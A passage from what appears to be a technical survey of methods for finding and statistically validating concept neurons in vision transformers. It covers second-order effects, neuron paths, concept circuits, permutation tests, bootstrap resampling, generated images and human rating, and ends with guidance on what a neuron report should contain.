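Direct effects understate a neuron's role because they leave out its activations on patches, which reach the class token only through attention. Ignoring normalisation, the second-order effect of neuron $j$ in layer $\ell$ is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{\ell' > \ell}\;\sum_{m}\;\sum_{i=0}^{N} h_j(i)\,\alpha_i^{\ell',m}\; P\,W^{\ell',m}\,\mathbf{v}_j ,$$

where $h_j(i)$ is the activation on token $i$, and $\alpha_i^{\ell',m}$ is the attention that the class token pays to token $i$ in head $m$ of layer $\ell'$. $W^{\ell',m}$ is the linear map that the head applies to what it moves, and $P$ maps the class token to the embedding.

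For example, suppose a dog neuron has an activation of 4 on six patches and 0 on the class token, so its direct effect is zero. If a later attention head gives each of those patches a weight of 0.05, the head adds 6 × 4 × 0.05 = 1.2 times the vector $W\mathbf{v}_j$ to the class token.

Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the effects of all the neurons in layer 9 of CLIP ViT-B/32 with their averages over about 5,000 images. ImageNet accuracy was 52.3% when they removed the indirect effects this way and 29.6% when they removed the second-order effects. They attribute the difference to self-repair, in which later layers compensate for the missing neurons. Later layers cannot compensate for the removal of a second-order effect because it is subtracted from the finished embedding. The 29.6% figure therefore measures what the neurons contribute in normal operation, and the 52.3% figure measures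 the model's accuracy without them, after any compensation.

The second-order effects were largest in layers 8 to 10. Each neuron had a significant second-order effect on fewer than 2% of images, and a single direction in CLIP's embedding space approximated that effect well. Gandelsman and colleagues described each direction with a few words or phrases and found that many neurons combined unrelated concepts, such as ships and cars.

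They then used the descriptions to generate pictures meant to mislead CLIP. About 23 of 100 pictures made it confuse dogs and deer, compared with about 6 using descriptions based on indirect effects and less than 1 using random neurons. Success rates for the four other pairs of classes were lower, between 5 and 8 in 100, but still the highest of the methods compared.

The method leaves out a neuron's influence on later feed-forward layers and on where later attention heads attend, so a neuron that affects the output mainly through those routes would look unimportant even if the model relies on it.

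### Neuron paths

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, searched for influential feed-forward neurons in several layers at once. Their method, NeuronPath, selects one neuron per layer for each image. It scores a set of $N$ neurons with activations $\bar h_1, \dots, \bar h_N$ by scaling them all from zero to their normal values and following the probability $F$ of the correct class:

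$$\text{JAS} = \Big(\sum_{n=1}^{N} \bar h_n\Big)\int_0^1 \sum_{l=1}^{N} \frac{\partial F(\alpha \bar h_1, \dots, \alpha \bar h_N)}{\partial h_l}\, d\alpha .$$

JAS stands for joint attribution score. In practice, the integral is an average over 20 steps. The score equals the drop in $F$ from zeroing the neurons only when there is one neuron. With several, it also multiplies each neuron's activation by the other neurons' gradients. For activations of 2 and 1 with average gradients of 0.1 and 0.3, zeroing both neurons lowers $F$ by 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.3 = 0.5, but the JAS is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. The average score for one model was 1.0086, but a probability can't change by more than 1. The JAS is therefore useful for ranking sets of neurons but not for measuring their effect.

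The search starts in the first layer, tries every neuron and keeps the one with the highest score. It then tries each neuron in the second layer together with the first choice, and continues this way to the last layer. For a model with 12 layers, this requires computing 36,864 scores per image, while scoring every possible path would require about $7 \times 10^{41}$. The search can miss the best path because it never revises an earlier choice.

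To test the paths, Wang and colleagues zeroed or doubled the selected neurons and measured the change in ImageNet accuracy. They compared these neurons with the most active neuron in each layer and with paths from Influence Pattern, an earlier method that follows gradients from the input. The changes below are in percentage points.

| Model | Zeroed: most active | Zeroed: Influence Pattern | Zeroed: NeuronPath | Doubled: most active | Doubled: NeuronPath |
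|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | +0.07 | −0.50 | −2.40 | −0.33 | +2.04 |
| ViT-B/32 | −0.15 | −1.24 | −3.81 | −0.45 | +3.06 |
| ViT-L/32 | +0.16 | −1.41 | −5.28 | −0.86 | +5.02 |
| MAE-B/16 | −2.80 | −15.67 | −26.50 | −1.00 | +7.28 |

Zeroing just 12 of ViT-B/16's 36,864 neurons, selected by NeuronPath, lowers its accuracy by 2.4 points, while zeroing the most active neurons has almost no effect in the three supervised models. However, NeuronPath selects neurons using the correct label of each test image, so the gains from doubling their activations could not be obtained on unlabelled images. The comparison also puts selection by activation at a disadvantage, because it uses raw activations without a comparison set.

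The paths depend on what an image shows. In most layers, some neurons appeared far more often than others in the paths of a given class, and similar classes tended to have similar paths. One could therefore look for dog neurons by counting how often each neuron appears in the paths of many dog images.

### Concept circuits

Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, build a separate circuit for each concept in an image, and each circuit can include several neurons per layer. A circuit starts from a neuron whose activation on the image is in the top 1% of its activations over the dataset. The method sets this neuron's activation to zero and measures how much the activation of each neuron in the next layer falls. It adds a neuron to the circuit if its activation falls sharply and it shares enough of its most activating images with the first neuron. It then repeats the process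 from each added neuron.

Kwon and colleagues ablated feed-forward neurons in ViT-B/32, Swin and a CLIP vision transformer. They report these results in the appendix and measure accuracy instead of the class score, because layer normalisation can hide changes in the scores. Their main ablation results, an average drop of 8.60 in the class score, come only from convolutional networks.

| Model | Intact | Random neurons removed | Circuits removed |
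|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 76.61% | 77.19% | 58.47% |
| Swin | 81.92% | 81.34% | 36.92% |
| CLIP | 62.19% | 59.75% | 23.78% |

The model clearly uses these circuits to classify images, but the control matches only the number of neurons removed. Circuits start from unusually active neurons, so part of the difference could come from removing more activity. The test also removes every circuit found for an image, including those for the background, so it doesn't show that a particular circuit is specific to dogs.

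### Attention modules

Researchers can also intervene on attention heads. In *From Concepts to Components*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025) looked for the heads associated with each ImageNet label in ViT-B/32. For 200 training images of a label, they measured the cosine similarity between what each head adds to the class token and the classifier's weights for that label. The three heads with the highest average similarity form a module. For "tabby cat", these heads were mostly in the final layers.

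Su and colleagues then multiplied the output of these heads by a factor $s$ between −1 and 1. Accuracy on the target label fell to 0%, but the model still recognised most other labels. Errors on the full validation set increased, more for some modules than for others. Su and colleagues suspect that the model also loses labels similar to the target, so the protocol measures related concepts separately.

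The 0% figure is weaker evidence of necessity than it seems, because a negative factor reverses the heads' contribution instead of just removing it. If a module adds 4 to the score for "tabby cat", setting $s = 0$ removes those 4 points, but $s = -1$ subtracts another 4. Since the selection favours heads that point towards the label, reversing them should lower the label's score even if the model doesn't need them. The comparison with an ordinary ablation should therefore use the result at $s = 0$.

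### Choosing neurons by activation or by attribution

Attribution methods estimate how much each neuron contributed to a particular output. The simplest multiplies the activation by the gradient, $h_j\,\partial F/\partial h_j$. Computing this estimate for all 36,864 neurons takes one forward and one backward pass, whereas ablating them one at a time takes 36,864 forward passes. The estimate fails in the same cases as ablating single neurons. In the example with two redundant neurons, a small change to either leaves the answer unchanged, so both gradients are zero.

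| | Activation | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the neuron respond to dogs? | Did the neuron contribute to the answer "dog"? |
| Requires | Images with and without dogs | An output to explain |
| Can include | Dog neurons that the model hardly uses | Neurons for lawns or leashes that the model does use |
| Can miss | Neurons that contribute but respond to many things | Dog neurons whose role others duplicate |

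Activation is a better guide to when a neuron contributes than to which neurons contribute most. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* reports a correlation of 0.547 between activation and relevance across images for one strongly activating neuron, compared with 0.111 across neurons. Even for one neuron, activation is an incomplete guide, since Oikarinen and Weng traced most of a neuron's effect to images outside its top 100.

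In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, choosing neurons by activation or by JAS made little difference to accuracy. They kept five feed-forward neurons per layer, selected for each class on 80% of its images, and zeroed all the others. On the remaining images, accuracy across all 12 layers was 53.2% with neurons chosen by activation and 54.1% with neurons chosen by JAS. The two methods may still have chosen different neurons, because different sets can lead to similar accuracy. Selecting neurons separately for each class also gives the network some information about the correct answer, since images of dogs pass through a network that keeps only neurons chosen for dogs.

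Attribution is harder to apply to a concept that the model doesn't predict. ImageNet has no class for rain, so a classifier trained on it has no "rain" output to trace back. With CLIP, the similarity between an image and the word "rain" can serve as the output. For other models, a linear probe can provide a score, but attribution then explains the probe's output rather than the model's.

Average precision and attribution work best in sequence when the goal is to find dog neurons that the model uses. Average precision first narrows the network to perhaps 50 neurons that respond to dogs, and attribution then ranks those 50 by their contribution to the dog classes. Group ablation tests the top-ranked neurons. Neurons with low attribution should stay on the list until that test, because redundancy may be hiding their role. Edits to sparse features, such as removing "blue feathers" from a blue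 jay, need the same controls.

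## Checking the chosen neurons on new images

The neuron that ranks first in a search usually scores lower on new images. Its measured score is its true score plus an error that depends on which images were in the sets, and choosing the highest of 36,864 scores tends to pick a neuron whose error raised its score. Suppose 100 neurons each have a true AUC of 0.80 and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.03. The highest measured AUC will be about 0.875, but that neuron will average 0.80 on new images.

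### Chance finds

Neurons with no relation to the concept can also pass. Suppose every neuron is active on 30% of images, whatever they show, and a search keeps the neurons that are active on at least 14 of 20 dog images. If the images are independent, each neuron passes with probability

$$P(X \ge 14) = \sum_{k=14}^{20} \binom{20}{k}\, 0.3^k\, 0.7^{20-k} \approx 0.00026.$$

Multiplying this by 36,864 gives about 10 neurons. If neurons resemble one another, the expected number of false finds stays the same, but they tend to come in groups, which can make them look more convincing.

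A second test on 20 new dog images removes nearly all of the 10 neurons that passed the first test by chance. These neurons will each be active on about 6 of the new images on average, and the expected number that pass again is 0.0025. But a neuron that is active on 90% of dog images has a 99.5% chance of passing both tests.

Ranking by AUC has the same problem. With 50 positive and 50 comparison images, the best of 36,864 independent neurons unrelated to the concept would have an AUC of about 0.74. With 500 of each, it would be about 0.58.

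The second set is a valid test only if it had no influence on the search. A researcher who tries another pooling rule after seeing the results needs a third set. Photographs of the same dog should all go into the same set. A random split leaves the same distractors in both sets, so images from a different source are a stricter test.

### Setting the threshold by permutation

A permutation test measures how high the scores would be if the labels were unrelated to the activations. The researcher keeps the activations fixed, shuffles the labels "dog" and "not dog" among the images, recomputes all 36,864 scores and records the highest. The threshold is the 95th percentile of the highest scores from 1,000 shuffles. If no neuron were related to the concept, the chance of any neuron exceeding this threshold would be 5%. The score has to be comparable between neurons, as the AUC is, or the neurons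 with the largest activations will determine the threshold.

In the example with 20 dog images, a permutation test with a large comparison set would raise the threshold from 14 to about 17. The chance of any false positive would then be about 2%, but a neuron with 90% coverage would fail the test 13% of the time. More images would reduce both error rates.

The alternative is to test each neuron separately and correct for the number of tests. If $r$ of $R$ shuffles score at least as high as the real labels, the p-value is $(r+1)/(R+1)$, the formula in *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026). The Bonferroni correction divides the usual limit of 0.05 by the number of tests, so a neuron's p-value would have to be below about 0.0000014, which requires more than 737,000 shuffles. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026), which looks for concept neurons in models of tabular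 data, uses a Bonferroni correction with a formula instead of shuffles, but that formula assumes that neurons' scores are independent. Recording the maximum doesn't require this assumption, because each shuffle preserves the relations between neurons.

Permutation tests work well with held-out images. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), a study of visual neurons in monkeys, grouped the neurons using one set of images, measured correlations on another set, and compared them with those from 10,000 shuffles.

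Scores can beat those from shuffled labels even when the network has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which standard analysis of a brain scan found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. Similarly, the paper shows that some components of a language model with random weights correlated with the sentiment of film reviews. A correction for multiple tests would remove that result, but other effects are clearly above chance even though they are no larger than in a random network. In *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, the observed scores beat every shuffled score even in comparisons involving an untrained ViT-B.

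Running the same search on an untrained copy of the model provides a second baseline, which helps test whether training produced a green detector. A neuron with random weights may really respond to green, so finding a neuron that does so in the trained model isn't enough to show that training caused the response.

### Guarantees for a measured score

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculate how far a measured score can be from the true one. They consider a neuron $f$ and a list $C$ of candidate labels. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

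$$\sup_{c \in C}\big|\widehat{\text{sim}}(f,c) - \text{sim}(f,c)\big| \le r\!\left(\frac{\delta}{|C|}\right),$$

where $\widehat{\text{sim}}$ is the score on the sampled images, $\text{sim}$ is the score over the whole population, and $r$ depends on the type of score. The true score of the chosen label is then at most $2r$ below that of the best label. The result assumes that the list is finite and that the images are independent draws from one population. For the AUC, with $n$ images of which a share $\rho$ show the concept,

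$$r(\delta) = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\rho(1-\rho)n}}.$$

The argument also works for one concept, with 36,864 neurons taking the place of the labels. With 1,000 images, half of them showing dogs, there is a 95% probability that all the measured AUCs are within 0.17 of their true values. For one neuron chosen in advance, the margin is 0.09. If only 1% of the images show dogs, the margin for all 36,864 neurons is 0.85, which is too wide to be useful for a score between 0 and 1. These are worst-case limits, and typical errors are much smaller.

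Simulations by Yan and colleagues showed the same difficulty with rare concepts. When the concept appeared in 0.1% of images, estimates of AUC and coverage were much less accurate than those of selectivity and IoU. The result they call a guarantee of faithfulness covers only sampling error. The best label on the list can still be wrong if all of them are poor, and the guarantee does not apply to images from another source.

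### Resampling the images

Yan and colleagues measure stability with the bootstrap. They draw 100 datasets from the original images with replacement, each the same size as the original, so an image can appear several times or not at all. They label the neuron on each dataset and count how often each label occurs. They then add labels to a set $S$, starting with the most frequent, until the set accounts for at least 95 of the 100 runs.

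They also give a lower limit on the probability that $S$ contains the desired label $c^*$. With $K$ runs, of which $k$ gave a label in $S$,

$$P(c^* \in S) \ge \sum_{i=0}^{K-k-1}\binom{K}{i}p^i(1-p)^{K-i},$$

where $p$ is the chance of a wrong label in one run. For $K = 100$ and $k = 95$, the limit is over 99% if $p$ is 0.01 but only 44% if $p$ is 0.05. The theorem assumes that $c^*$ is on the list and that its true score exceeds every other label's by a fixed margin, which a researcher rarely knows. The formula also treats the runs as independent, although they all reuse the same images, so an unrepresentative collection could mislead most of them together.

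The table shows how often a neuron's most frequent label appeared, and how many labels it took to cover 90% of the runs.

| Model | CLIP-Dissect: top label | CLIP-Dissect: labels | Network Dissection: top label | Network Dissection: labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 66.9% | 3.11 | 79.2% | 2.08 |
| ViT-B/16 | 51.2% | 5.93 | 91.3% | 1.34 |
| ConvNeXt-Base (convolutional) | 53.7% | 5.61 | 27.8% | 6.99 |

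On ViT-B/16, CLIP-Dissect's most frequent label came up in only about half of the runs, so a single run is weak evidence for a label. Network Dissection was far more stable, but its labels may still be poor. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, found that labels from a version of Network Dissection had an average correlation of only 0.03 with neurons in ViT-B/16, compared with 0.18 for CLIP-Dissect. Their test used only the class token, which has no activation map, and this put Network Dissection at a disadvantage.

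The same resampling works for a ranked list of neurons. The researcher draws new positive and comparison sets with replacement, recomputes every neuron's score and ranks the neurons again. After 100 rounds, each neuron has a range of scores and a count of how often it reached the top 10. *Can neurons speak?* (2026) ranks features linked to types of brain cell this way, with 200 rounds. A neuron that reaches the top 10 in 97 of 100 rounds is a safer choice than one that reaches it in 55, even if their original scores were almost equal.

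Resampling takes little extra time because the activations stay the same. For CLIP-Dissect on ConvNeXt-Base, 100 rounds increased the running time by about 30%, though a larger vocabulary makes the increase much bigger. Resampling the images used to select a neuron produces a range around an inflated score, so the interval in a report should come from the held-out images.

### Generated images

An image generator can supply new pictures for concepts that have no labelled photographs. *CoSy* uses one to test neuron labels. It turns each label into a prompt, generates 50 pictures, and computes an AUC for how well the neuron's activations separate these pictures from a control set of ordinary photographs. For 50 class outputs of ViT-B/16, the average AUC was 0.99 with the correct class names and 0.49 with random ones.

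The results below are for 50 neurons near the end of each network. Nobody knows the true functions of these neurons. MILAN is a labelling method that generates free-form descriptions, and DINO ViT-S/8 is a small vision transformer.

| Labelling method | ViT-B/16 | DINO ViT-S/8 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| INVERT | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.96 |

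INVERT has an advantage because it chooses labels by AUC. MILAN's scores may be low partly because the generator does poorly with descriptions such as "white areas".

An image generator prompted for a dog may add grass and a collar that the prompt doesn't mention, so a grass neuron could get a high AUC for "dog". The control photographs also need checking for dogs, as in any comparison set. If a test of "dog" used all of ImageNet's validation images as controls, 11.8% of them would show dogs, and even a perfect dog neuron would have an AUC of only about 0.94.

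The positives are also all synthetic and the controls all real, so a neuron that responds to the look of generated pictures would score well for any label. *CoSy* found slightly higher activations on generated pictures than on photographs of the same class, in the class outputs of four models. *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* (Sen Sarma, Hitzler and Vasserman, 2026) found the opposite in 64 hidden units of a convolutional scene classifier, comparing each photograph with a picture generated from a list of its objects. For neurons whose label matched an object in the photograph, the photograph produced the higher activation in 65.7% of pairs.

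That share rose to 95.9% when they instead chose neurons that were strongly active on the photograph. Much of this increase probably comes from selection, since an activation chosen for being high will tend to be lower on any other picture. Generating the comparison images as well, with prompts such as "an empty lawn", would remove most of the difference in style between the two sets.

*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* uses generated pictures to reject labels. It first keeps neurons with a clear preference, measured by a high ratio of the 99th percentile of their activations to the median. That ratio would need adjusting for hidden units after GELU, whose median can be close to zero or negative. It then groups each neuron's top 20 images, uses CLIP to propose two concepts per group and generates pictures of each concept. The activation rate is the share of a concept's pictures that activate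 the neuron more than 99% of ordinary photographs do. For one ResNet-18 neuron, the rate was 0.98 for "curly dense coat" and 0.26 for "small round beards".

The average rate for ResNet-50 was 86.29%, compared with 57.91% for CLIP-Dissect. But the method discards labels with a rate below the initial average before recalculating it, which is bound to raise the result. The average without this step was 72.87%, and leaving out neurons with no clear preference raised even that figure. The rate also measures only how many images of the labelled concept activate the neuron, so a neuron that responds to all furry animals could reach 100% for "dog".

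### Human raters

People can label real images more reliably than a prompt can, but three ratings for each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images would cost about $600 for one neuron and one label. In most earlier studies, raters saw only the images that activated a neuron most, which mainly measures selectivity at the top of the activation range. Oikarinen and colleagues instead estimated the correlation between a neuron's activations and the presence of the concept over the whole validation set. They chose correlation because it passes the sanity checks for scores.

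A small random sample would not work for rare concepts. If 0.1% of images show the concept, a sample of 90 has a 91% chance of containing none. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore used importance sampling, which draws informative images more often and gives them less weight. The probability of drawing image $i$ was roughly

$$q_i \propto |\bar a_i\,\bar c_i|,$$

where $\bar a_i$ is the neuron's standardised activation and $\bar c_i$ is SigLIP's standardised estimate of whether the concept is present. An image that is ten times as likely to be drawn as in a uniform sample gets a tenth of the weight. This reached the same accuracy with about one thirtieth of the images.

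Raters were wrong about 13% of the time. For a rare concept, most positive ratings may then be mistakes. If a concept has a 1% chance of being in an image and two raters both report it, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{0.87^2 \times 0.01}{0.87^2 \times 0.01 + 0.13^2 \times 0.99} \approx 0.31.$$

Replacing the fixed 1% with SigLIP's estimate for each image reduced the number of ratings needed by a further factor of about five.

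The main study covered 1,000 pairs of neurons and labels, with 90 images per pair and two raters per image. The cost fell from an estimated $108,000 to $720. In a pilot with five ResNet-50 neurons, this design had an expected error of 12% to 16% of the true correlation. The pilot used neurons with clear concepts such as "lizard", so errors may be larger for vaguer concepts.

For 100 neurons in the last block of ViT-B/16, the best labels came from linear explanations limited to one concept. Their average correlation was 0.15 with the fixed 1% and 0.24 with SigLIP's estimates, compared with 0.12 and 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect. Linear explanations also use SigLIP to choose their labels, so the fixed 1% gives the fairer comparison. Their lead there is not much larger than the standard errors of about 0.02. Two methods based on large language models did worse than CLIP-Dissect on these neurons.

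A search for a single concept can take even less work. Whether an image shows a dog doesn't depend on the neuron, so the same ratings can be used to check every candidate neuron. The sample should include images that strongly activate each one.

### Error margins

Dalal and colleagues define a labelled neuron's error margin as its false-alarm rate at a given threshold. They measured it in the last hidden layer of their scene classifier, setting each threshold as a percentage of the neuron's maximum activation. Neuron 43 had the label "central reservation", the strip between the two sides of a main road.

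| Threshold | Google images without the concept | ADE20K images without the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | 85.0% | 44.9% |
| Above 20% of maximum | 58.0% | 34.3% |
| Above 40% of maximum | 19.7% | 14.9% |
| Above 60% of maximum | 2.9% | 3.8% |

Dalal and colleagues interpret the error margin as the chance that a detection is wrong, but that chance, like selectivity, also depends on how common the concept is. If 1% of images showed a central reservation and all of them passed the 40% threshold, only about 5% of the images that passed would show one.

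Requiring several neurons to be active together lowers the false-alarm rate. Three neurons for "skyscraper" each passed the 20% threshold on 21% to 27% of Google images without skyscrapers, but all three passed it on the same image only 3.0% of the time.

Dalal and colleagues tested 33 concepts at four thresholds on ADE20K images to check whether the margins held on new data. In 72 of the 132 tests, the false-alarm rate was significantly lower than on Google images. They then ran a second test on only the concepts that had passed, so this test repeats the selection problem and adds little evidence.

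### Evidence from vision transformers

| Method | Vision transformers tested | Part of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap for labels | ViT-B/16 | Last encoder layer |
| *CoSy* | ViT-B/16, DINO ViT-S/8 | Layers near the end |
| *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* | ViT-B/16 | Second-to-last layer |
| Importance sampling with human raters | ViT-B/16 | Feed-forward layer of the last block, class token only |
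| Error margins | None | – |

These tests mostly cover the last layers of the network. Searches for object neurons often work better in slightly earlier blocks, where labels or error rates from the last layers may not apply. Held-out images, permutation and resampling don't depend on the architecture.

### What to report

A report of a concept neuron should let someone else repeat the measurement. For an invented dog neuron, it could contain the following:

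| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model | ViT-B/16, supervised on ImageNet, with the exact version of the weights |
| Layer and neuron | Block 9, hidden unit 1,207 |
| Where the neuron is read | Feed-forward layer, after GELU |
| Pooling | Mean of the 20 highest patches, without the class token or outliers |
| Positive set | 400 photographs of dogs of many breeds and sizes |
| Comparison set | 4,000 photographs without dogs, including cats, wolves, leashes and empty lawns |
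| Selection | Highest AUC of 36,864 neurons on separate sets of the same size, with a permutation threshold of 0.57 |
| Held-out AUC | 0.94 (95% interval 0.92 to 0.96) |
| Held-out coverage | 324 of 400 dog images, or 0.81 |
| Held-out selectivity | 324 of 364 active images, or 0.89 |

The report should also state the activation threshold, which the researcher has to fix before using the held-out images. It should give the concept's frequency alongside the selectivity, because this neuron's selectivity would be 0.45 instead of 0.89 if only 1% of images showed dogs. Separate results for cats, leashes and small dogs show where the errors occur. To claim that the model uses the neuron to recognise dogs, the researcher also needs an ablation result.
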